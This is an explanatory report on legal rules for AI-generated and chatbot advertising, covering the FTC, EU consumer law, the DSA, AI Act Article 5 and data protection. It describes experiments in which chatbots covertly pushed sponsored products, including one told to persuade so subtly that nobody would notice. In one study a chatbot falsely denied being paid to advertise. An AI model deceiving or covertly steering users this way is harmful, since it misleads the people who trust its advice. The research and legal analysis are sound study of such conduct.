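An ad can be deceptive even if everything it says about the product is true. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) treats an ad's disguise as material in itself, because people give more weight to a message that seems to come from someone independent and might not have read it at all if they had known it was an ad.

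In 1967 the FTC objected to a newspaper column that described restaurants' dishes and chefs in the style of a feature article, and asked for it to be labelled "ADVERTISEMENT" in clear type. In 1976 it acted against an encyclopedia company whose salespeople got into homes by posing as survey researchers. A company may break the law by gaining entry this way, even if the customer learns the truth before buying. A bookseller later combined disguise with personalisation by mailing ads that looked like reviews torn from a magazine, with a ripped left edge and part of an unrelated article on the back. Each had a sticky note with the recipient's first name and the words "Try this. It works! J."

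Search engines are the nearest precedent for chatbots. Since 2002, the FTC has taken the view that people expect a search engine to rank results by relevance, so hiding that someone paid for a result is deceptive. People plausibly expect at least as much impartiality from an assistant that answers in sentences and gives reasons.

A label can prevent this deception, but only if people notice and understand it. The FTC wants labels in plain words that people see at the same time as the ad, so a label that appears only after a click comes too late. The test is whether reasonable consumers recognise the ad as advertising, and misleading a significant minority of them is enough for a violation. In 1967 the FTC warned that an ad might copy an article so exactly that the word "advertisement" would be meaningless. In a later case over fake news sites selling weight-loss pills, it alleged deception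 even though some of the sites had the word "Advertorial" in small print.

### The European rules

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive reaches similar results in a different way. Its standard is the average consumer, who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect.

Article 6 covers misleading actions, where a trader gives false information, or presents true information in a way that is likely to deceive, about matters such as the product's main characteristics, its price, the trader's motives or the nature of the sales process. Article 7 covers misleading omissions, where a trader leaves out, hides or blurs information that people need for an informed decision. This includes failing to identify the commercial intent of a practice, unless that intent is already apparent from the context. A practice breaches either article only if it is also likely to change a decision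 about buying. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice held that such decisions include entering a shop.

The EU has a blacklist that covers some kinds of disguised advertising, and regulators need not show that a blacklisted practice affected anyone's decision. One entry bans editorial content in the media that promotes a product without making clear that the promotion was paid for. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that the payment need not be money, in a case where a fashion retailer had given a magazine free photographs. Another entry, added in 2019, bans search results that do not clearly disclose paid ads or payments for a higher ranking.

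The Digital Services Act goes further for online platforms, where an ad must show on whose behalf it appears and the main reasons why this person is seeing it. From those reasons, the runner in the shoe ad example would learn something about what the shop has guessed about him, which he could not learn from an ordinary "ad" label. The UK kept the rule on commercial intent in its 2024 Act, and the industry's own codes include a version of it.

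### "This is an ad" and "this was made by AI"

Ad labels and AI labels now compete for space on the same ads. An ad label shows that the message comes from a seller, so buyers have reason to trust its praise less. An AI label shows how the words or pictures were made. If a woman in a video says that a mattress cured her back pain, viewers can learn from the ad label that the mattress company is behind the claim and from the AI label that the woman may not exist.

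As of November 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *AI disclosure label*, AI labels were mandatory for at least some ads in the European Union, India, China and New York. The EU rule is Article 50 of the AI Act, whose duties on visible labels have applied since 2 August 2026. It has several parts:

- Developers must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.
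- Whoever uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose it. A deepfake is an image, recording or video that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.
- AI-written text needs a disclosure only if its purpose is to inform the public on matters of public interest, and not even then if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

Article 50 does not require a visible AI label on most generated ad copy. This includes the text of the shoe ad and the loan ad, though it must still be labelled as advertising.

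New York's law is narrower. Since June 2026, anyone who makes an ad for their own goods or services must conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer they know to be in it. A synthetic performer is a computer-made figure that looks like a human performer but not like any identifiable one. A text-only AI sales chatbot does not count. The fine is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 after that.

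AI labels depend on several steps, any of which can fail. According to Rijo, the generating tool may embed an invisible mark, the advertiser declares the AI material, and the platform checks for marks before a viewer sees a label. In 2024, Meta's "Made with AI" label appeared on real photographs that people had only retouched, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info" after complaints. Viewers who saw that label learned little about whether the picture was misleading.

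Labels saying that AI wrote a text can affect sales. In *Generative AI as a market intermediary* (2026), David Holtz of Columbia Business School discusses a long-running randomised trial on a car-selling platform in Asia. Shoppers saw summaries of customer reviews, some with a note that AI had written the summary. Compared with identical summaries without the note, those with it increased engagement early on but reduced purchases later. Holtz suspects that the effect may not be general, since it rests on only a couple of the trial's many groups. Buyers also can't tell from such a note whether the seller paid to shape the summary.

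### Whether people notice ads in a chatbot's answers

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked products into its answers. The software inferred interests, personality and details such as occupation from each person's questions. It then picked a product for the topic from a list of ten "bidders", and the model mentioned that product wherever it was relevant. The 179 participants spent about half an hour on everyday tasks, such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter, without knowing the study was about advertising. Some got no ads, some unlabelled ads, and some ads with a blue "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the answer. Each version ran on two OpenAI models, the older GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4o, which made six groups of 28 to 31 people.

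Between 67% and 88% of people in the ad groups noticed products or brands, but fewer saw them as advertising. One participant assumed the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Others thought the advertisers' links were references. About half of the people shown the "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and four clicked on it. The link would probably be inadequate by the FTC's standard.

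People were more inclined to ask the chatbot itself, and roughly 18 participants questioned it about the ads or told it to stop. One asked whether anyone was paying it to advertise and later complained that it had said no. A false answer to that question is deceptive even if the ads are perfectly labelled.

In another session, the chatbot drafted a cover letter for a teaching job and slipped in praise for Canva, a design tool. If the applicant had sent the letter, the employer would have read an ad presented as the applicant's words. Even if the chat window had labelled the ad, the employer would not have seen the label.

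With GPT-4o, participants rated the chatbot with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than the one with no ads. The labelled version scored lower than the unlabelled one on every scale. Tang and Shin (2026) write in their own article for general readers, *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, that the ads influenced people's choices about products. The study supports this only weakly, because it recorded ratings and written answers but no purchases.

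Holtz, who is also a part-time visiting researcher at OpenAI, points out that the sample is small, which makes findings of "no difference" hard to interpret. The ratings have the same problem, since each comparison has about 30 people on each side. Tang and colleagues mention another limit, which is that their chatbot advertised at every opportunity, almost eight times per conversation on average. Rarer ads might annoy people less but be even harder to spot.

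Holtz also asks whether the findings are specific to chatbots or would also hold for sponsored search results. A much larger experiment included that comparison.

### The book-choice experiments

In January and February 2026, Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University ran the two preregistered experiments reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 frequent eBook readers in the United States to choose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 well-regarded Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. Software marked a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

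The experiment had five conditions. With search placement, participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. With chat placement, they talked to an AI assistant that showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first and the original catalogue descriptions. The other three conditions used assistants instructed to push people strongly towards the sponsored book. The first did not disclose this. With the second, participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label beside those products. The third was told to persuade so subtly that nobody would notice, and to keep all its descriptions about the same length.

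Each chat participant talked to one of five leading models of the time, three American (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2).

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score | Kept the book over $1 | Change after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
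| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Persuasion with warning and label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot did not significantly change people's choices. Hardly anyone noticed the undisclosed paid placement, even in search, which partly answers Holtz. Instructing the chatbot to persuade more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Under that instruction, the share ranged from 48% for GPT-5.2 to 68% for Claude Opus 4.5. The differences between models were not statistically significant, with only about 80 people per model.

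Participants first said whether they had noticed any bias, and those who said yes then picked out the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of those picks that really were sponsored, with zero for anyone who had noticed nothing. Participants had difficulty noticing the bias, but those who did notice were usually right about which books were sponsored, with 80% of their picks correct in the plain persuasion condition.

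The low figure in the labelled condition is ambiguous because the survey asked about "bias". A person who saw the label but thought the promotion was fair could truthfully answer no, so 40% is not the share of people who saw the label.

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead. The share who took the dollar did not differ significantly between conditions. The researchers conclude that the assistants had created real conviction, since people who had merely given in would have traded the book for cash. That conclusion seems too generous, because more than 60% of the people in every condition preferred one dollar to a book that cost several times as much. The figures do show that persuaded people wanted their books no less than anyone else did.

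The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the choice again. The resulting drop of five points is small partly because only people who had kept their book could give it up. In the labelled group, about 155 people had kept theirs, and 23 of them, roughly one in seven, now switched to the dollar. In the search group, about one in thirteen switched.

### What a label leaves in place

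Persuasion raised the choice of sponsored books by 34.4 percentage points above chat placement. The warning and label reduced this effect by 5.7 points, about a sixth, but the reduction was not statistically significant. The uncertainty ranges from a 15-point reduction to a small increase, and even a 15-point reduction would have left more than half the effect in place. The researchers recruited both groups in the same way, but the unlabelled group took part in January and the labelled group in February.

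Disclosure corrected the false belief that the assistant was neutral, at least among readers who took it in, but most of those readers could still be steered. One reason is that only the sponsored books carry the label. In the conversations, the tactics most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly, followed by connecting the sponsored book to the reader's tastes. These are correlations, since the models chose their own tactics, but they suggest that much of the steering happened in the descriptions of the unlabelled books.

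The models also used much the same arguments with or without a sponsorship label. Occasionally they presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Qiu and Mei describe a kind of influence that no label can reach, because the answer never names the product. Suppose that a dominant treadmill maker pays for an assistant to recommend treadmills in general when people ask about getting fit. The chance of a sale then runs through the category:

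P(x | u, c) = Σ P(x | X, u, c) · P(X | u, c)

As before, x is the product, u the user's preferences and c the situation. X is the category that the answer emphasises, and the sum runs over all the categories it might emphasise. Suppose half of the people who get an answer about treadmills buy this maker's model, and nobody else does. If 20% of answers emphasise treadmills, the maker sells to 10% of those who ask. Raising that share to 60% triples its sales, to 30% of those who ask, even if no answer names the brand. An assistant could disclose that a treadmill company had paid to influence its answer, but there would be no particular sentence to mark as the ad.

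The most important reply to the claim that labels fail is that an informed person may still like the product. A label exists to let people decide for themselves, so a reader who sees "Sponsored" and wants the book anyway has not been wronged. The survey gives this some support, since people in all five conditions were about equally confident that their book suited them.

The software had picked the sponsored books at random, so they were on average no better than the rest. The increase from about a quarter to more than half came from the presentation. The people who gave up their books after the debriefing seem to have learned something from it that they had not learned from the label, although hearing about an experiment in manipulation may have put them off a book they would have enjoyed.

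Another reply is that the stakes were low. Nobody was spending their own money, all the books had good reputations, and readers who don't much mind which novel they get have little reason to resist a suggestion. The FTC is slower to act over cheap things that people buy often and can easily judge, because a seller who disappoints them loses the next sale. By contrast, people spend more on a mattress and compare more before buying, which should make them harder to steer, but they buy one so rarely that they can't learn from the last time and may rely more on advice. We can't tell from the book experiments which of these effects matters more.

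We also don't know how far the results extend beyond eBooks and a single session. The researchers think a real advertiser might do better, since it could match products to people instead of promoting them at random. But repeated use could make shoppers more suspicious. We shouldn't assume that 55% of people buying a mattress or taking out a loan would follow a labelled assistant. The finding that a label leaves most of the influence in place seems more likely to apply elsewhere, because the reasons for it have little to do with books.

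The openly sponsored assistant sold more than the one that tried to escape notice, 55.5% against 40.7%. If regulators require only disclosure, a seller loses little by complying and can still push as hard as it likes. The Princeton researchers therefore suggest separating recommendation from commercial goals, auditing the instructions that models receive, or limiting the techniques that shopping assistants may use. The major chatbots have so far kept ads apart from their own answers, which is a version of the first proposal.

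### The mattress recommendation, with and without a label

The unlabelled recommendation breaks the oldest rules in advertising. The man asks for advice, the assistant presents a paid choice as its own judgement, and he would probably give it less weight if he knew about the payment. This meets all three elements of the FTC's test, even though the facts about the mattress are true. It also breaks EU rules because the assistant does not disclose a commercial intent that is not apparent from the context. The blacklist's ban on undisclosed payment in search results may apply as well, if a court treats a question to an assistant as a search query. That reading is reasonable because the directive defines ranking by the prominence a product gets, whatever the technology.

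The labelled sales assistant meets the recognisability rule if the label is clear and appears with the recommendation. A small link that half of users miss would not be enough. The rest of the conversation must also be consistent with the label. If the assistant calls itself the customer's independent adviser, or denies that anyone is paying for the recommendation, it creates a false impression that the word "sponsored" may not undo.

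An advertisement's individual claims must still be true and fair. Suppose it warns that a rival's mattress may feel too firm but doesn't mention that the sponsored one is just as firm. The shopper will conclude that the sponsored mattress is softer. A regulator could treat the omission as misleading, even though every sentence is accurate.

The assistant's opinions are harder to classify. If it says "I think this is the best mattress for you" when it would have said the same of any mattress whose maker had paid, it misrepresents the basis for its opinion. But people know that salesmen are paid to be enthusiastic, and a clear label puts the assistant in the same position. Courts could rule either way. The assistant probably breaks neither rule if it avoids false comparisons but describes the sponsored mattress warmly and at length and gives each rival one dull line.

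## The EU's ban on manipulative AI techniques

Rules against deception do little about an AI assistant that steers shoppers without stating anything false. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans manipulative as well as deceptive techniques, but only when they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, and most advertising does not meet that threshold.

### Five conditions

The ban applies to anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it. It can therefore reach the company that supplies an ad system as well as the advertiser that runs a campaign on it, even if their contract makes the advertiser answerable for every ad. The rest of the article contains five conditions:

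1. The system uses a subliminal technique, or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive one.
2. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
3. It does this by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision.
4. As a result, the person takes a decision that he or she would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

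To be banned, an ad must meet all five conditions at once. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) treat the middle three as a single condition and require a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A breach can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission cites the size of these fines as one reason to interpret the ban narrowly.

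An amending regulation of July 2026 left the 2024 wording of Article 5(1)(a) unchanged but added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Commission is consulting on guidelines for the new bans until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). In June 2026, the European Commission's web page for the older guidelines, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), listed no revised edition.

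### Deceptive and manipulative techniques

The Act does not define the techniques it bans. The European Commission describes deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people. The mattress retailer's false midnight deadline fits that description. A chatbot that occasionally makes up facts may not fit it, especially if its developer has warned users about errors and built in safeguards, and it is not used in a sensitive area such as health.

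The Commission interprets purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. They typically exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's circumstances. One of the Commission's examples is a system that writes highly persuasive messages and tailors them using someone's personal data, to the point of causing significant harm. This could describe the worst cases of generative personalised advertising.

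The European Commission applies the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques even if no human intended the manipulation. It notes that a model can pick up such techniques from its training data, citing *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. Software that learned by trial and error that pleading keeps shoppers on the page could therefore fall under the ban, even if no employee ever read the message. The Commission makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the developer has taken precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. A company that measured only sales would have trouble relying on that exception. The Commission's position is close to the philosophical view that a system manipulates if its designer took too little care to prevent it from doing so.

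Labelling an ad is not a complete defence. *Recital 29* of the Act, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation but are not rules, covers techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist. An ad that openly guilt-trips people can therefore count as manipulative under the Act, even though Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum require manipulation to be hidden.

### Subliminal advertising

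The ban on subliminal techniques originated in a 1950s scare. In 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, announced that he had flashed the messages "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" during films at a New Jersey cinema, each for a tiny fraction of a second. He claimed popcorn sales had risen by more than half and Coca-Cola sales by 18%. Vicary never published proper data, and later tests failed to reproduce the effect. In 1962 he admitted to the trade paper *Advertising Age* that he had collected too little data to be meaningful.

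The UK's Television Act 1964 barred very brief images, or any other device, that could influence an audience without its full awareness. In 1974 the US Federal Communications Commission declared subliminal techniques in broadcasting contrary to the public interest. European law has banned subliminal techniques in television advertising since 1989, and the current directive on audiovisual media, which the European Commission cites as a precedent, keeps that ban. The evidence that these techniques work is still thin. *The EU’s AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, a commentary on the draft Act, mentions a meta-analysis that found a small, statistically insignificant effect from subliminal stimuli.

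A broadcasting regulator can look for a subliminal message by checking the film frame by frame. A tailored text ad has no subliminal message to find, because every word stays on the screen for as long as the reader likes. But the reader can't see why the system chose these words, what it left out or what it showed to other people. In the book-choice experiments, most people didn't notice that an undisclosed sales assistant was biased, although they could read all of its arguments.

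The European Commission has tried to broaden the concept of subliminal techniques. Besides flashed images and masked sounds, its examples include misdirection, which means drawing attention to some content so that people miss other content. It also says subliminal techniques can leave people unaware of an influence, "how it works, or its effects" on their decisions. If not knowing how an influence works were enough, nearly all advertising would be subliminal, since few people could explain why a jingle works on them. But requiring the stimulus to be imperceptible would exclude all readable text. A regulator dealing with generated text will probably do better to rely on the ban's reference to "manipulative or deceptive" techniques.

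### When an ad distorts a decision

An ad can meet the second condition through its objective or its effect. The objective may be that of the developer, the advertiser or the system, and it need not appear in any manual or sales brochure. The European Commission gives the example of a chatbot that uses advertisements to exploit users' emotional dependency and push them into very harmful financial decisions.

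The third condition, appreciable impairment, means a substantially reduced ability to make an informed and autonomous decision. To make an informed decision, a person must understand the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. Hardly any shoppers know how the system might affect them, so a strict regulator could find some impairment in many ads.

Authorities normally assess how a technique would affect an average member of the targeted group. For highly personalised manipulation, the European Commission also allows them to consider its effect on a specific individual. An ad generated for one person has no wider audience whose average reaction could be estimated, so the individual assessment may become more important than the group one.

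The fourth condition concerns what the person would have decided without the technique. The Commission considers it enough that the technique is likely to change a decision, an approach it borrows from older consumer law. But the article uses "reasonably likely" only about harm, so a court could ask for proof that someone actually decided differently. This would be hard to prove for a single customer. Even the book-choice experiments, which measured the effect of persuasion on whole groups, could not show which readers would otherwise have picked a different book.

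The ban protects people only from being led into harmful behaviour. In its first review of the list of prohibited practices, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the European Commission concluded that Article 5(1)(a) did not cover systems that make fake nude images of real people, because these systems do not manipulate their victims into doing anything. Lawmakers therefore needed a separate ban for these systems.

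### How much harm is significant

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Neither the Act nor the guidelines sets a minimum sum. The European Commission asks authorities to consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. The provider (the supplier of the AI system) or deployer (the business that uses it) must also have been able to foresee the harm. For instance, a developer is not responsible if a user becomes depressed because of life events unrelated to the system.

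The ban is hardest to apply to advertising that causes small losses to many people. Suppose a false deadline leads a million shoppers to each pay €15 more than they would have paid after comparing prices. The seller gains €15 million, but no individual shopper has suffered significant harm. The Commission treats the number of victims as relevant, but it also wants the effect on individuals to be "always material and significant in each case". On that reading, the number of victims can make a significant harm worse, but a million trivial losses don't add up to one. The article itself can be read more broadly because it mentions significant harm to a "group of persons". A court could decide that the million shoppers are a group that has lost €15 million.

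Recital 29 covers harms that add up over time. If a shopper lost €15 to false deadlines every week for a year, she would be €780 poorer, which could well be significant for someone on a low income. To show this loss, an authority would need records of the ads she saw over the whole year.

The threshold is also uncertain for outright fraud. In the 2026 review, the European Commission wrote that AI systems made for scams may fall under the ban if they cause significant financial harm, and that it would watch how member states interpret that requirement.

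### Lawful persuasion in the guidelines

The European Commission describes persuasion as transparent influence that respects a person's autonomy. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it gives relevant and accurate information and explains what the AI system is for and how it works. Manipulation is covert in most cases, and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Consent can also make a technique permissible, as when a language-learning app openly tells its users that it uses subliminal techniques and they freely agree.

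Several of the Commission's examples concern advertising or shopping:

- A system that makes personalised recommendations from people's preferences, using transparent algorithms and giving users control, is engaged in persuasion.
- A system that secretly infers shoppers' emotions, so that it can offer them higher-priced products at the moment when they are more likely to buy, is engaged in manipulation.
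- Using AI to tailor ad content to people's preferences is not inherently manipulative, as long as the ads use none of the banned techniques and do not exploit vulnerabilities in harmful ways.

Most real ads fit neither description well. Few advertisers explain what the software behind an ad is designed to achieve, and buyers' and sellers' interests only partly overlap. An ad that does not fit the Commission's idea of persuasion is still lawful under Article 5(1)(a) unless it meets all five conditions of the ban.

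According to *Recital 29*, "common and legitimate commercial practices", for example in advertising, should not "in themselves" count as harmful manipulation if they comply with the applicable law. This is weaker than an exemption for advertising. An advertiser that breaks consumer or data protection law can't rely on it, and the words "in themselves" mean only that tailoring an ad with AI does not by itself prove manipulation. But the recital suggests that the ban will mostly catch ads that another law already forbids. The Commission likewise treats compliance with other laws as a sign that a practice is not manipulative.

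### Objections and the case for a narrow ban

The original draft of Article 5(1)(a) covered only subliminal techniques and only physical or psychological harm. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* objected to the focus on stimuli that may have little effect and asked lawmakers to recognise other techniques that distort behaviour. Lawmakers did so by adding the words "purposefully manipulative or deceptive", and the final Act also covers financial harm.

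The commentary's other proposals were less successful. It proposed counting lost time and lost autonomy as harms, and requiring informed consent for experiments that materially change people's behaviour. It argued that small influences can grow over time, because people's choices shape their later preferences and algorithms then learn from those preferences. It also proposed treating personality differences as vulnerabilities if companies measure and exploit them. This last proposal could cover the shoe ad, since the shop measured how outgoing the man was and used the result to sell to him, but it would need a strict test of exploitation to avoid covering every ad that suits its reader.

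Another weakness is that the Act names no specific tactics. Consumer law has a blacklist of banned practices, such as hiding payments for search rankings, that a company can check, but under Article 5(1)(a) it has to guess whether making a shopper feel guilty appreciably impairs their ability to decide. The Commission's examples help, but many of them already describe the system as harmful or exploitative, which is what the company needs to work out.

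A narrow ban is easier to defend because other EU laws also restrict manipulation. EU consumer law forbids misleading and aggressive practices without any threshold of significant harm, and the Digital Services Act bans dark patterns on online platforms. A broad ban with vague terms and very high fines could also deter useful products. The European Commission gives the examples of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking and security training that tricks employees with imitation phishing messages. It considers neither likely to cause significant harm, so both fall below the ban's threshold and remain legal.

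The ban still adds to consumer law by protecting people when they are not acting as consumers. It also lets authorities act against a system's supplier before anyone has used the system, which a complaint about a single ad could not achieve.

In the 2026 review, most of the member states consulted saw no need to change the list of prohibited practices, and just over 10% of the 547 respondents to a public consultation proposed additions. The European Commission thought that the existing bans already covered the most harmful dark patterns and addictive designs, though it promised to monitor them. This is not strong evidence that the ban is wide enough, because the consultations took place in mid-2025, when authorities had almost no experience of applying it. The case for keeping the ban narrow depends on how well consumer law deals with the manipulation that Article 5(1)(a) does not cover.

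### The five test ads under Article 5(1)(a)

| | Banned technique | Distorted decision | Significant harm | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe ad | No | Unlikely | No | Escapes at the technique |
| Loan ad | Arguable | Possible | Likely if the loan is expensive | Could be caught |
| Unlabelled recommendation | Yes, deceptive | Likely | No | Escapes at the harm |
| Labelled sales assistant | Depends on its arguments | Possible | No | Escapes at the harm, if not before |
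| Pleading assistant | Probably manipulative | Possible | Not from one purchase | Escapes at the harm |

The Commission accepts the kind of tailoring used in the shoe ad. The ad is labelled and true, and its line about group runs leaves the man able to decide whether he wants the shoe.

Of the five ads, only the loan ad has a realistic chance of meeting every condition. If the woman borrows €500 and pays €100 a month to postpone repayment, after six months she will have paid €600 and still owe the original €500. That is significant harm for someone already short of rent. The lender's best defence is that it used no banned technique, since the ad is labelled and gives the correct interest rate. An authority could reply that the system recognised her desperation and wrote the ad to exploit it, or that "tonight" in large type was meant to keep her from thinking about the cost. The authority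 would also have to show that she was unlikely to have taken the loan without that technique. The ban in Article 5(1)(b) on exploiting vulnerabilities, such as a person's economic situation, fits this ad better.

The unlabelled recommendation is deceptive and breaks consumer law, but it is probably legal under Article 5(1)(a). The man gets a decent mattress that he might not have chosen, and any extra cost is unlikely to be significant. If a hidden payment led the same assistant to recommend that he put his savings into a worthless investment, the ad could meet all five conditions.

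The ban does not cover the labelled sales assistant for the same reason, even if the assistant slants its comparisons. If the stakes were higher, the label would count in the assistant's favour but would not by itself decide whether the ban applied.

The pleading assistant makes shoppers feel guilty without good reason, and some will find it hard to resist even though they can see what it is doing. But a shopper who buys one unwanted candle loses very little. The answer could change if the assistant learned which customers were lonely and pleaded with them every week, because they might become dependent on it and lose more than the price of a candle. The European Commission gives the related example of a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, with a risk of serious psychological harm.

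## Advertising aimed at a person's weaknesses

The loan ad is labelled and accurate, and it may contain no manipulative technique. The problem seems to be that it targets a woman who can't pay her rent. Several EU laws protect people in a weak position, but they define weakness differently, and debt counts under only some of them.

### The vulnerable consumer

EU consumer law usually judges an ad by its likely effect on the average consumer. Article 5(3) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive sets a different standard for people who are particularly vulnerable to a practice or product because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity. A letter announcing a lottery win might not fool the average adult but could easily fool someone with dementia, so a court would judge it by its effect on the average person with dementia.

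The rule applies only if the vulnerable people form a clearly identifiable group and the trader is in a position to foresee the effect on them. It only changes whose reactions count when a court decides whether an ad is unfair, and doesn't forbid advertising to vulnerable people.

Debt, grief and exhaustion are not on the directive's list. In its 2021 guidance on the directive, the European Commission tried to fill this gap by treating the list as open and accepting that vulnerability can depend on context. For highly personalised practices, the guidance even allows a court to take the perspective of the single person the trader targeted. One of its examples resembles the loan ad. In it, a trader knows that a lender has turned a consumer away because he can't pay, and uses this to target him with credit offers. But the guidance doesn't bind courts, and a judge could still hold that the list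 covers only the three causes it names.

The UK has since written the wider reading into law. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, people can be vulnerable because of their age, health, credulity or "the circumstances they are in", among other things. A British court could therefore treat rent arrears as a source of vulnerability within the ordinary meaning of those words.

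### The AI Act's second ban

Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. As with the ban on manipulative techniques, the system must have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. But an authority doesn't have to identify a manipulative technique or show that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired, so a lender can't use the absence of either as a defence.

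Recital 29 gives people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples of those in a specific social or economic situation. The Commission's guidelines on the ban add temporary conditions such as unemployment and over-indebtedness. They exclude loneliness because anyone may experience it, and leave its exploitation to Article 5(1)(a). So a system that exploits debtors can fall under the second ban, while one that exploits lonely adults can be banned only if it uses a manipulative or deceptive technique.

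The guidelines also describe an algorithm that aims ads for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are in severe financial difficulty. The system uses where they live to target them without them disclosing their debts, so an inferred weakness can be enough.

Exploiting a weakness is different from serving people who have it. A credit union that offers cheap loans to people behind on their rent uses the same information as a payday lender, so a ban on all targeting based on that information would cut those people off from the better offer.

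The article covers significant harm to "that person or another person". Unlike Article 5(1)(a), it doesn't mention harm to a group, so it would be harder to argue that many small losses add up to significant harm.

### Sensitive data and minors

The Digital Services Act bans two kinds of ad targeting on online platforms, whether or not the ads exploit or harm anyone. Article 26(3) forbids ads based on profiling that uses special categories of personal data. Article 28(2) forbids ads based on profiling that uses a user's personal data when the platform is aware with reasonable certainty that the user is a minor. Platforms may still show minors ads chosen in other ways, such as by the subject of a video.

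The special categories listed in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) are data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs and trade union membership, along with genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. Under the GDPR, a company can process such data if the person explicitly consents, but the ban in the Digital Services Act has no exception for consent.

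The GDPR gives special protection to health data but not to financial data, such as a bank balance or a late rent payment. IAB Europe, a trade body that represents digital advertising companies, wrongly describes financial information as having this protection. A platform that profiles people by their debts must still obey the GDPR's ordinary rules, but it doesn't breach Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act.

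Inferred data can count as sensitive. *Explaining special category data* (Rijo, 2026) points out that sensitive data can be inferred from ordinary signals alone in a bid request, the message that invites advertisers to bid for a space on a page. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation. In 2024, it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even though the buyer might have been ordering for someone else.

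The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) concludes that the Digital Services Act has so far failed to show whether large platforms' measures stop their ad systems from harming users. It is also unclear whether the Act treats chatbots as online platforms.

### What a conversation gives away

People tell chatbots about some of their weaknesses outright, as when a woman types that she is two months behind on her rent. They imply others. A man who asks whether he can drink while taking sertraline, an antidepressant, may be depressed. A chatbot can also infer a weakness from patterns of use, such as short, despairing messages sent at three in the morning.

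These clues differ in legal status. The question about sertraline probably reveals health data, but the unpaid rent does not, even though the woman states it plainly. Mood falls in between, because a bad day at work is not a medical condition but weeks of hopeless messages may suggest one. A system could move from ordinary to sensitive data within one conversation without anyone planning it. In an earlier report on AI agents, the ICO listed unintended inference of special category data among the risks.

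In its report of 13 November 2026, the ICO says companies need to understand which inferences influence the ads people are shown and whether any involve special category data. It asks for evidence about data sources, purposes and controls, and doesn't want companies to rely on suppliers' labels or contractual promises alone. An advertiser that buys an audience called "home essentials" would have to find out how the supplier put it together.

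The ICO also thinks people should be able to understand how their prompts, earlier interactions or inferred interests affect the ads they see. For the loan ad, "you asked about rent" would be a true explanation. If the system had inferred that the person was short of money, "we think you are short of money" would be more useful, but a lender is unlikely to want to display it.

The ICO also sees a possible benefit in some of the new systems, which may need less personal information because they use less detailed signals or involve fewer intermediaries. Fewer companies would then learn about the woman's rent, but the system could still choose the loan ad.

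### Documented and feared targeting

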